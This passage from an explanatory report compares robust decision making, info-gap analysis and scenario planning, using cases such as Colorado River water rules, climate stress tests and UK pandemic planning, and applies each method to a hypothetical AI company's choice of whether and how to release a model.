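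The analysts had varied six uncertain inputs and found that the plan led to high costs only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. They then tested a version with the same early investments in which managers would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency adopted this version with some extra recycling and storage, which cut the failures to 25. A more ambitious plan would have removed almost all of them, but the agency judged it too hard to carry out.

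So the agency changed its plan, and RAND reports that even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported the new one. However, the drop from 120 failures to 25 was simulated and doesn't show that Southern Californians got cheaper or more reliable water. The account also comes from RAND, which did the work.

Louisiana worked with RAND on a much larger scale for its 2012 coastal master plan, a 50-year, $50 billion programme of levees and restored marsh that the state legislature approved. In 2025 the state cancelled one of the plan's most prominent projects, a channel costing about $3 billion that would have carried Mississippi sediment into sinking wetlands. Its costs had grown and many fishers opposed it. A project that performs well in simulated floods can still be cancelled because of pressures the simulation leaves out.

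### The Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the big dams on the Colorado River, has used these methods in a decision with much more at stake. About 40 million people depend on the river, and the rules for sharing its water in dry years expire at the end of 2026. Scientists expect the river to get drier but do not agree on how fast, or on the odds of any particular flow. Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft environmental study of the new rules, explains the analysis. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, the family of methods to which RDM belongs.)

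The Bureau tested each option against 1,200 futures running to 2060, which combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It scored robustness as the share of futures in which an option met a goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell, one of the two main reservoirs, above 3,500 feet in every month. That level is ten feet above the lowest at which the lake's dam can generate power. The Bureau used the scores to rank the options and did not present them as probabilities of success.

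It then looked for the kind of drought that would make each option fail. One option, called Supply Driven, would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a decade. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The river averaged 11.8 million in the worst decade on record, from 2012 to 2021. The option would therefore probably fail if that drought recurred, and officials can see this weakness without estimating the probability of another such drought.

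The analysis also influenced which options reached the draft. In 2023 the Bureau put a public tool online that let anyone design a strategy for running the reservoirs and see where it failed. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. The Bureau says the tool played a major role in shaping one option in the draft and helped federal agencies set the goals behind another.

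In a comment published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of environmental groups called the draft an important step forward because it no longer assumed that the river would soon recover. But Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reports that some experts thought the cuts too shallow in some scenarios and the flow estimates too optimistic. The optimistic estimates are the bigger problem for RDM, because an option can look robust when it is not if the futures it is tested against are too mild. Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) does warn, however, that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs.

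Callihan (2026) reports in *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* that the final study kept the approach, again with 400 flow sequences. Bolster (2026) reports in *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* that the government's plan imposes cuts on Arizona, California and Nevada but leaves upstream reductions voluntary. Snider (2026) calls the approach cautious in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona* but thinks it may still end in court.

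In August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework with detailed rules for only the first two years. RDM analysts tend to recommend revisable plans like this, but a government might also choose one because the seven states that share the river cannot agree. The department credits its talks with the states and ideas from their proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the robustness scores affected the final choice.

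There is also no result to judge yet. When the department announced its decision, the two main reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The Bureau had already applied the same family of methods in a 2012 study of the river. Water levels still fell to record lows, though nobody can say what they would have been without the study.

### Terrorism insurance and defence

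RAND also used RDM during the 2007 debate over renewing the federal terrorism insurance programme, when Congress wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model through thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount a future Congress would pay to uninsured property owners.

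The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing, and so concluded that the programme would be costly. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption would have reversed that conclusion. Congress renewed the programme, and RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though Congress might well have renewed it anyway.

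Defence planners have mostly tested the method or recommended it. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) examined which mix of air-launched weapons the US military should stock. They simulated many thousands of 20-year series of military campaigns and looked for a mix that performed well across them. The answer depended partly on the rules for restocking after each campaign, which an analyst comparing fixed stockpiles could easily have missed. Lempert and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. It shows that the calculation is feasible but gives no evidence that the Pentagon bought different weapons as a result.

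Three years later, another RAND team reviewed methods for planning the US Air Force's future capabilities and recommended RDM in *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019). The team also held a workshop with Air Force staff, who doubted that suitable models existed and that the service had enough people with the right skills. The team suggested starting with a single investment decision and a mostly qualitative analysis, which they thought would take 8 to 12 months.

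None of these cases shows that RDM led to better results than the organisation would have got without it. A convincing test would compare agencies that used RDM with similar agencies that didn't, over enough years for some of the dangerous futures to occur. RDM's developers have tested parts of the method in laboratory and field studies, and they accept that it needs much more evaluation.

### When the model is wrong

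All the futures in an RDM analysis come from the analysts' model, so running it 1,000 times cannot reveal a danger that the model leaves out. For example, Hallegatte and colleagues point out that all the models behind the sea-level estimates in the IPCC's 2007 report misrepresented how ice sheets move. The range of those estimates therefore understated the real uncertainty.

The release model has a similar gap, because it assumes that not releasing carries no risk. Suppose instead that holding back the company's AI system sends customers to a careless rival, which raises the chance of catastrophe by p/10. Option C then fails in all 12 futures and D passes in all 12. This structural change matters more than most changes to p and L, and the analysts would never have found it by varying those two numbers.

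RDM's defenders reply that they use models to explore the consequences of different assumptions, and that a model can be useful for this even if it predicts badly. They also search deliberately for failures. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) illustrates the method with a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. The researchers tested the policies in 1,611 futures, and a combination of the two held up best over a wide range of assumptions. While they wrote up their results, they left a computer searching for a future that would overturn the conclusion, and it found none. Such a search protects well against a convenient choice of futures, but not against a model that leaves out something important, such as an ice sheet or a rival. To catch such omissions, the board needs outsiders who will question the model's structure, and ideally a second model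 built on different assumptions.

RDM can also take a lot of work. The Colorado study needed three to six meetings with specialists for each of 17 resources, from fish to electricity, along with training for states, tribes and other agencies, and the Bureau already had a simulation of the river. Many organisations have neither the model nor the staff, but they can still do the simplest version, since the release case needed only two unknowns and a spreadsheet. Hallegatte and colleagues think no single method suits every investment, and recommend choosing from a menu according to the project's lifetime, cost and vulnerability. If the odds are well known, or the options are few and fixed, RDM is probably not worth the effort.

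### What an AI version would need

So far, people have mostly proposed RDM for AI governance rather than used it. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles for AI governance researchers, suggests simulating AI developers, governments and the public together, then searching for policies that perform well on several goals. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* argues that the field has too many interacting parts for traditional scenario planning to come close to full robustness. No oversight body appears to have published a complete RDM analysis of an AI decision.

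Analysts mainly lack a suitable model. For a release decision, it would have to connect the AI system's abilities to the number of people who might misuse it, the share of attempts that safeguards stop, and the damage from the remaining attempts. Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models already split damage into factors like these, and an RDM analyst could vary each factor widely instead of settling on one estimate. Loss of control has no comparable starting point, so analysts would probably need a separate model for each of the rival views.

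The model would also need to cover competitors, since a careless rival changed the result above so much. It would need to include the time between a warning sign and the harm, because Option D works only if the company can still act when the sign appears. A company that runs the AI on its own servers can switch it off, but one that has released its AI for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. For that company, D is much the same as B with a lower gain.

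The qualitative test that Leftwich and colleagues recommended to the Air Force may be the most practical place to start. They suggested it partly because adequate models of emerging technologies, including AI, might not exist. A board could similarly write down a dozen contrasting futures, judge each option in each of them, and record its reasons. Even that could take longer than a company is willing to delay a release, so staff would have to agree on the futures and the pass mark beforehand and update them for each new model.

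## Info-gap analysis: how wrong an estimate can be before a decision fails

Info-gap analysis can start from a single best estimate, even a poor one. Analysts state what an option has to achieve, then work out how far the estimate can be wrong before the option falls short. Robust decision making, by contrast, requires a set of futures that everyone accepts as a fair test, which a company in a hurry may not have. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, it grew out of a theory of mechanical reliability. An engineer may not know the odds of each load on a beam, but can calculate how much heavier than expected a load must be to break it.

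### The formula

In Ben-Haim's (2010) account of the method, an option d yields a reward R(d, u), which depends on an uncertain quantity u. The analyst has a best estimate of u, written ũ, and surrounds it with sets of possible values, U(α, ũ), where α is the size of the error. At α = 0, the set contains only the estimate. As α grows, the sets expand, each containing all the smaller ones. There is usually no largest set, because nobody knows how wrong the estimate might be.

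The decision-maker supplies a requirement r, the lowest acceptable reward. The robustness of an option is the largest error at which it still meets r in the worst case:

robustness(d, r) = the largest α for which R(d, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, ũ)

The analyst prefers the option with the higher robustness at the chosen r. Ben-Haim calls this robust-satisficing. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for seeking a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

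Errors in an estimate can also lead to a better outcome than expected. Opportuneness is the smallest α at which at least one value in the set yields a windfall, meaning a specified reward better than the one expected. A lower value is better because a smaller error could then produce the windfall. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, accepts that safety analysts care mainly about robustness and suggests using opportuneness to break ties.

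### The release decision with a doubtful estimate

In the release case, the best estimate of p is 0.1%. Suppose L stays at $100 billion and p can rise as far as 0.1% × (1 + α). In millions of dollars, the worst case is 900 − 100α for releasing now (A) and 780 − 20α for releasing with safeguards (B). Setting each equal to r gives

robustness of A = (900 − r) / 100

robustness of B = (780 − r) / 20

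The brackets in the table show the highest p that each option can tolerate.

| Requirement r ($ million) | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 (1%) | 39 (4%) |
| 500 | 4 (0.5%) | 14 (1.5%) |
| 750 | 1.5 (0.25%) | 1.5 (0.25%) |
| 800 | 1 (0.2%) | Fails at the best estimate |
| 900 | 0 (0.1%) | Fails at the best estimate |

The rewards are still expected values, so a board that sets r at zero requires the gain to cover the expected loss. Meeting that requirement doesn't guarantee that the catastrophe won't happen.

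B is more robust when the board requires less than $750 million, and A is more robust when it requires more. Ben-Haim regards such reversals as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty, in which the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. In the bottom row, the board requires $900 million, which is what A is worth at the best estimate. A has no robustness there because any rise in p makes it fall short. Each $100 million cut from the requirement adds 1 to A's robustness and 5 to B's.

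The reversal should worry an oversight body. If managers say the company needs $800 million from the model, info-gap analysis favours A, releasing it without safeguards. A board that saw only the ranking would not know that A's robustness is then only 1, meaning that A fails if p is more than twice the estimate. Ben-Haim's examples of requirements include a regulator's limit on the probability of failure and a break-even reward required by a fiduciary policy. A board should ask who set r and why, just as it should ask about L.

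The other two options complicate the choice when the required gain is low. Not releasing (C) yields nothing whatever p is, so it has unlimited robustness at r = 0 but fails if the board requires any gain. Option D, which adds a commitment to halt the service if precursors appear, does not yield a loss until p exceeds 35%. It is the most robust option for any required gain between zero and about $689 million.

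### What the committee learns

A committee that distrusts its 0.1% estimate no longer has to find a better one. It can ask whether p could be ten times as high, the point at which A stops covering its expected loss, or forty times as high, the point at which B stops covering its own.

Break-even analysis also gave limits of 0.25% and 4%. With one uncertain quantity, the two methods use mostly the same arithmetic, but info-gap analysis adds an explicit requirement and expresses the margin as a multiple of the estimate. That multiple may help directors who have no feel for the difference between 1% and 4% but have a view on whether their staff could be wrong by a factor of ten.

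The sets carry no information about which values are more likely, so α measures the size of an error and not its probability. B could therefore be likely to fail even with a robustness of 39. Ben-Haim leaves it to the decision-maker to judge how much robustness is enough. The scores also depend on anything the analyst holds fixed. If L is $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, A's robustness at r = 0 drops from 9 to 0 and B's from 39 to 3.

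The upside is small by comparison. Even A can gain at most $100 million if p is lower than estimated, because p can't fall below zero. If p is half the estimate, A yields $950 million, so its opportuneness for that windfall is 0.5. B can never yield more than $800 million.

### Sniedovich's objections

Moshe Sniedovich, who works in operations research (the mathematics of planning and decisions), has argued against info-gap analysis since 2006 and calls it "voodoo decision making". *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) gives a long version of his case.

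He objects first that the method judges every option by what happens around the best estimate. Ben-Haim recommends the method for severe uncertainty, when that estimate may be badly wrong or even a wild guess. Because the method attaches no likelihoods to the possible values, the analyst has no reason to believe that the truth lies near the estimate.

The search then moves outwards and stops at the first failure. Sniedovich calls everything beyond that point a "No Man's Land", because the analyst never learns how the option performs there. Info-gap analysis therefore prefers an option that passes everywhere near the estimate but fails almost everywhere else to one that fails only in one small pocket near the estimate. Engineers have long used the same measure, which they call the "radius of stability", but they apply it to small disturbances to a system whose normal state they know. Sniedovich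 thinks a method for deep uncertainty has to examine the whole range of possibilities, or at least a good sample of it.

His other main objection is that the method isn't new. Around 1940 the mathematician Abraham Wald proposed dealing with unknown odds by maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Sniedovich proves that info-gap robustness is a special case of maximin. Suppose the decision-maker chooses an option and an α, aiming for the largest α possible, and an opponent then picks the worst u in the set. The decision-maker may only choose combinations that still meet r after the opponent's move. The solution to this maximin problem is the option with the highest robustness.

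Sniedovich also objects that some papers bring likelihood back in by recommending the method for minimising the chance of an unacceptable result. Nobody can calculate that chance from sets without probabilities. He is hostile to the method, but others share some of his doubts. He quotes a 2013 review of ecological applications by Hayes and colleagues, who were concerned about the method's sensitivity to the first estimate, its local search, arbitrary choices about how errors grow, and ad hoc appeals to plausibility.

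### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local. The sets keep expanding, usually without limit, so how far the search goes depends on the option. The greater the robustness, the wider the range around the estimate over which the analyst can be confident. He agrees that changing the best estimate usually changes the decision, but says that using the estimate doesn't require believing it, since the purpose of the analysis is to find out how wrong it can be.

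He argues that maximin and info-gap analysis need different information. A maximin analyst has to specify how bad things can get, while an info-gap analyst has to specify what result is acceptable. With no limit on p, maximin always rejects release, because p could be 100%. Even with a limit, the two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose the committee is sure that p is at most 1% and is choosing between A and B. The worst case is zero for A and $600 million for B, so maximin selects B. If the committee needs $800 million, info-gap analysis selects A, which delivers that much as long as p is no more than 0.2%.

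Sniedovich answers that this comparison uses a maximin problem that omits the requirement, and that the two methods agree once it is included. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable limit on the uncertainty. Sniedovich is therefore right about the mathematics, but this matters little to a board, which can use a special case of an old method if it helps answer a useful question. The objection about the estimate matters much more, though how much depends on the problem.

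### When the estimate changes the ranking

In the release case, a new estimate changes both options' robustness scores but can't reverse their order. A meets the requirement as long as p is at most (1,000 − r)/L, and B as long as p is at most 5(800 − r)/L, with r and L in millions of dollars. Neither limit depends on the estimate. Each option's robustness is its limit divided by the estimate, minus 1, so the option with the higher limit always scores higher. With an estimate of 0.5%, the scores at r = 0 would be 1 for A and 7 for B, instead of 9 and 39.

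An option that fails at one value of p also fails at every higher value, so it cannot pass again beyond its first failure. At r = 0, B passes wherever A passes and in some other cases, so B is at least as likely to pass whatever the true odds are. Ben-Haim describes robustness as a proxy for probability in situations like this, and cites theorems that give the conditions under which this holds. He adds that animals looking for food and investors in financial markets often behave as robust-satisficers, which suggests to him that the strategy survives competition. But foragers and investors make the same kind of bet many times, while a society may face a catastrophe only once.

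The estimate starts to matter when a second quantity varies. B's safeguards are expected to leave 20% of the risk in place. Suppose this figure can also be too low, and the true share grows in step with p, to 20% × (1 + α), up to a maximum of 100%. The requirement is still r = 0.

| Best estimate of p | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 7 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1.8 |

Now A is more robust if the committee starts from 0.1%, and B is more robust if it starts from 0.5%. With the lower estimate, neither option fails until α is large. By α = 4, the analysis treats the safeguards as useless, so B is equivalent to A with $200 million less. With the higher estimate, both options fail while the analysis still gives the safeguards some value.

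Each option now passes in some cases where the other fails. If p is 0.9% and the safeguards don't work, A covers its expected loss but B doesn't. If p is 2% and the safeguards work as intended, only B does. The ranking depends on which kind of case the expanding sets reach first, and that depends on the estimate they start from.

The ranking also depends on how fast the analyst lets each error grow. If the company has tested its safeguards well, staff might let the remaining share grow only a tenth as fast as p. With the estimate of p back at 0.1%, B's robustness rises from 7 to 15, well above A's 9. The method does not determine the right speed. A 2010 policy brief from the London School of Economics (LSE), quoted by Sniedovich in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), calls the choice ad hoc and says that much of the art may lie in making it. A board should therefore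 ask to see the ranking from several starting points and with several error speeds. If the ranking keeps changing, the analysis has not settled which option to choose.

### Info-gap and RDM on the same climate problem

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) offers the most direct comparison with RDM. Robert Lempert helped to develop RDM and Jim Hall had applied info-gap analysis to floods, so the team had experience with both methods. The team compared paths for greenhouse gas emissions when warming might cross a threshold that triggers an abrupt change in the climate, and allowed for the possibility that governments would learn about that threshold over time.

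Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), which covers a manuscript of the study, gives details of the set-up. The team tested four strategies against 2,662 combinations of four uncertain quantities. They used McInerney, Lempert and Keller's adaptation of Nordhaus's DICE model. In this version, the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north, can collapse if carbon dioxide passes an unknown level.

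The two methods led to similar but not identical policy recommendations. Both represent uncertainty as many plausible futures, and users of both look for strategies whose success does not depend much on which future occurs. Hall and colleagues found three main differences. First, the steps come in a different order. An info-gap analyst works outwards from an estimate, while an RDM analyst starts by running the options through all the futures. Second, info-gap analysis measures gains and losses separately, as opportuneness and robustness, whereas regret, a common measure in RDM, counts a missed gain in the same way as a loss. Third, the methods handle imprecise information about probabilities differently.

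According to the manuscript, both methods summarise trade-offs for people who then have to judge, and neither gives a strict ranking. Sniedovich objects that this is a retreat, because Ben-Haim tells readers in his books to choose the most robust option. Treating the methods as aids to judgement is probably still better advice, given how easily the ranking of A and B changed above.

Sniedovich also asks why anyone would search outwards from an estimate when there were only 2,662 combinations and a computer could check them all. The question applies to an AI company too, because if staff can list the futures, they can look at every one, as in the 12-future table for the release case. Sniedovich could not check the study's results because the rewards came from a computer program and the manuscript did not list them.

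The agreement between the methods is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one problem with four strategies. Both analyses also used the same climate-economy model, so an error in that model could have skewed both results in the same way.

### Flood planning

The method suits flood planning because planners have a best estimate of how high the water will rise, know it may be wrong, and can say what level of protection they need. In *Robust Decisions Under Uncertainty*, a talk at the LSE, Hall (2010) presented info-gap analyses of flood defences on rivers and in the Thames Estuary. Hall warned that a robust plan usually performs somewhat worse than the best plan for the expected future. Planners therefore need to compare how much robustness each option adds with how much performance it gives up.

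Researchers in the flood studies also struggled with the problem of the estimate. In a 2009 case study, Hall and Harvey assumed that "values of u become increasingly unlikely as they diverge from û", where û is the best estimate. In 2010, Hine and Hall assumed instead that the true value would cluster to some extent around a central estimate. Sniedovich, who quotes both, points out that neither assumption is part of Ben-Haim's theory.

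This assumption may be reasonable for a river with a long record of water levels. It gives the analyst a reason to care about values near the estimate, but it is also a judgement about probability, which the method was meant to avoid. A 2009 report from England's Environment Agency found it paradoxical to rely on this assumption when the uncertainty is severe. The assumption is even harder to defend for an AI catastrophe, because the estimate isn't based on a long record.

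There seems to be no public account of a flood authority building a different defence because of an info-gap analysis and then learning whether it had chosen well. The LSE brief, written with advice from members of the UK's official committee on climate adaptation, lists the method alongside maximin and other decision rules, but cautions that it covers errors in a model's inputs and not in its structure. Ben-Haim would dispute this, since he allows the uncertain quantity to be a whole function, such as the curve that links warming to damage.

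### A thin record in defence

Ben-Haim has written or co-written most of the public work on info-gap analysis in defence, and nearly all of it is theory or illustration. In *Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making*, an article for the US Army War College's journal, Ben-Haim (2015) advises planners to identify the goals they must achieve, then choose the plan that achieves them over the widest range of surprises.

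*Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) models more formally how a government should divide its budget between competing kinds of defence. ("Knightian" uncertainty is uncertainty without known probabilities.) In the model, the government sets a level of expected utility (expected loss with gains and risk aversion added) that is good enough, and maximises robustness at that level. Ben-Gad and colleagues conclude that this will usually be better than maximising expected utility when the likelihood and outcome of a war are extremely uncertain, and that it shifts money towards some kinds of defence and away from others. They also think it helps to explain how governments already seem to spend. If so, governments may have arrived at similar budgets without the method, which makes the method's influence hard to detect.

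Armed forces and weapons laboratories have at least heard of info-gap analysis. Ben-Haim's résumé lists conferences at an Israeli military research centre in 2014 and 2016, a five-day workshop at the arms maker Rafael, and several courses at Los Alamos and Sandia, two US nuclear weapons laboratories. It also lists 16 funded projects, but only one was for an armed force. That was a $30,100 study of aircraft faults for the US Air Force in 1988–89, more than a decade before his first book on info-gap decision theory. The conferences, workshop and courses are not evidence that anyone later bought different weapons or changed a war plan.

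The newest defence paper, Ben-Haim's *Asymmetric uncertainty and strategic interaction* (2026), considers two opponents, one much more uncertain than the other. He proves that the more uncertain side has less robustness for the outcomes it must achieve but better prospects of a windfall. He then applies the idea qualitatively to the Cuban missile crisis and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Because we already know how both episodes ended, they can illustrate the concepts but can't show whether a planner who used those concepts at the time would have chosen better.

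## Scenarios in climate policy and civil emergency planning

In scenario planning, planners describe several different futures in words, work out what each would mean for them, and check whether their plans would still work. They don't need the best estimate that info-gap analysis requires or the computer model that RDM usually requires. Climate scientists and emergency planners have relied on scenarios for decades, so there is a long record of what goes wrong.

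### How a scenario exercise works

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has twice used the method on AI. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains the steps. In 2023 staff picked five critical uncertainties, meaning very important factors that could go either way, such as how fast AI improves and how far countries cooperate. They defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible and self-contradictory ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative. Staff then wrote each of the five as a narrative.

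Officials who use the scenarios ask how they would meet their objectives in each future, where their plan would fail, and what they would need to monitor to know which future was approaching. If an action helps in several futures, there is a good case for taking it now.

For the release case, the board might choose three yes-or-no uncertainties, which give eight combinations: whether the model helps attackers much more than tests suggested, whether warning signs appear before serious harm, and whether a careless rival releases a similar model. If the model doesn't help attackers, the question about warning signs doesn't apply, so four of the combinations reduce to two, leaving six in total. The next table shows four of the six.

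| Future | A: release now | B: add safeguards | C: do not release | D: safeguards and a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers, careful rivals | Full gain | Slightly lower gain | No gain | Lower gain than B |
| Much help, warning signs, careful rivals | Serious harm likely | Some attackers get through | No harm from this model | Company halts in time |
| Much help, no warning, careful rivals | Serious harm likely | Some attackers get through | No harm from this model | Halt comes too late |
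| Much help, warning signs, careless rival | Serious harm likely | Attackers use either model | Attackers use the rival's model | Attackers switch to the rival's model |

Option D looks weaker here than it did in the RDM analysis because its halt comes too late in the third future and achieves little in the fourth. Staff could improve it by promising to pass any warning signs to the regulator and other developers. This would take little effort, and staff could think of it without a value for p or L. But they can't tell from the table whether C is better than D, because that depends partly on how likely the third future is.

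### Exploratory scenarios, worst cases and stress tests

The futures in that table are exploratory scenarios. They come as a set, and the contrast between them shows planners how differently things could turn out.

A reasonable worst-case scenario is a single scenario that describes the worst plausible form of a risk, after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. UK officials use it to judge how much capacity a disaster would require, such as hospital beds or mortuary space.

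In a stress test, a supervisor specifies a shock and checks whether an institution would survive it. A bank might have to show how much capital it would have left if house prices fell by a third, which the supervisor can compare with a minimum. The Government Office for Science also uses "stress testing" to mean testing a policy against each of its scenarios, with no pass mark.

### Should climate scenarios carry probabilities?

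In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, produced with six computer models, but gave no likelihoods for them. Climate scientists used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, so policymakers wanted to know how seriously to take 5.8°C.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to the missing likelihoods, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that a response to warming has to start with an assessment of how likely it is. According to a later summary of the dispute (IPCC, 2007), Schneider and others expected that people without probabilities would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. One group of critics offered a 90% range of 1.1 to 4.5°C. Another team got 1.7 to 4.9°C, partly by giving every emissions scenario equal weight. Anyone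 designing a sea wall could have used the information that both ranges excluded 5.8°C.

Two of the scenario authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Emissions in 2080 depend on political and economic choices that nobody has made yet, so past frequencies are a poor guide. The report's lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted to pass review.

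Other researchers took a middle position. Any exact path has almost no chance of coming true, because there are infinitely many, but a scenario can represent a cluster of similar paths, and people can judge one cluster likelier than another. Although that judgement is still subjective, critics of the scenario authors thought experts should make it because, as the IPCC explains, decision-makers will otherwise make it themselves without the established techniques for controlling bias.

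*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) suggests moving probabilities to the end of the analysis. Analysts first look for a policy that does well across many scenarios, then work out how likely the scenarios where it does badly would have to be for another policy to be better. This is close to break-even analysis, applied only to the probabilities that could change the decision.

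### The highest-emissions pathway

Schneider's fear about how people would use scenarios came true with a later set. In 2011 climate modellers adopted four pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Its developers intended it as a high-end case in a world without climate policy, but many studies of floods, crops and heat deaths called it "business as usual", which most readers would take to mean the expected future.

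In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized the description of RCP8.5 as "business as usual". They pointed out that the scenario assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which exceeded some estimates of recoverable coal, while the world was already moving away from coal. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 closely and that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, but noted that carbon cycle feedbacks could still push greenhouse gas concentrations higher than expected.

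Both sides were partly right, because they had different uses in mind. An extreme pathway is a sensible test for a coastal nuclear power station, which has to withstand unlikely extremes, but a poor basis for estimating the average cost of climate change. Confusing the two uses also did political damage. In May 2025 President Trump's executive order on scientific standards cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science.

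### What climate stress tests captured and missed

Financial supervisors began running climate stress tests around 2020. The Bank of England asked the largest UK banks and insurers to estimate their losses over 30 years in three scenarios: early government action, late and sudden action, and no further action. Serious warming would mostly come after those 30 years, so the Bank moved the damage it expected between 2050 and 2080 into the test period. In 2022 it reported that the losses would reduce annual profits by roughly 10 to 15% on average. It did not use the results to set capital requirements.

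In its 2022 climate stress test, the European Central Bank estimated that 41 banks would together lose about €70 billion under its short-term scenarios. It warned that this figure significantly understated the risk, partly because data was scarce and the scenarios did not include an economic downturn. About 60% of the banks it examined had no framework for climate stress testing. That may have been the most useful finding, since a supervisor can require a bank to build such a framework.

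The tests captured the cost of a sudden carbon tax better than the cost of extreme warming. A 2023 report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter criticised the models behind many financial scenarios for leaving out tipping points, sea-level rise and mass migration. As a result, some firms estimated only small economic losses from disastrous warming, using a damage function like those behind the social cost of carbon.

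In 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, replaced its damage function with one from a new study in *Nature*. The change raised its estimates of physical damage several times over. The journal retracted the study in December 2025 after critics found errors in the data. Supervisors can act on the figures from a stress test, but those figures are only as reliable as the model that converts the scenario into losses.

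### How the UK planned for a pandemic

UK pandemic planning shows what can happen when officials rely on one scenario. In 2018 a briefing for the incoming health secretary put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, based on three in the twentieth century, and deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. The 3% covers all flu pandemics, including mild ones, so it isn't the chance of one that kills 750,000 people.

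In *Module 1 report* (2024), Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, lists the worst-case death estimates from the government's confidential risk assessments.

| Assessment | Flu pandemic | Other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Neither column describes an event like COVID-19, a new coronavirus disease that killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Officials had based the second column on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease, which spread much less easily. Their expert committee had called an outbreak of that kind likely, but said it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The assessments still gave a death toll in the hundreds.

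The assumptions about countermeasures made the gap worse. The flu scenario left out any response that might slow the disease, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. So nobody had to work out what contact tracing would require if a new disease spread nationwide, and the UK entered 2020 without a system it could expand.

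Hallett concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She rejects some witnesses' description of COVID-19 as a black swan, a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. Reliance on a single scenario is the first of five flaws Hallett identifies in UK risk assessment. The others are planning to cope with a disease instead of stopping it, neglecting how one crisis sets off others, overlooking vulnerable people, and failing to connect the assessment to a plan.

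Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies team from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach. Her team lacked the staff to write several scenarios for each risk, and she thought a country could prepare general capabilities and adapt them. Her concern about staffing is fair, since the public register listed 89 risks in 2023 and three scenarios for each would make 267. A government could avoid most of that work by writing extra scenarios only for risks that would disrupt the whole country at once, such as a pandemic or a long power cut.

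A second scenario might not have been enough anyway. The assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it and received only two interim plans that public health agencies had written for their own use, so Hallett doubts that a national one existed. If officials can list a scenario for a decade without preparing for it, adding more scenarios may not make them better prepared.

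### What the UK changed

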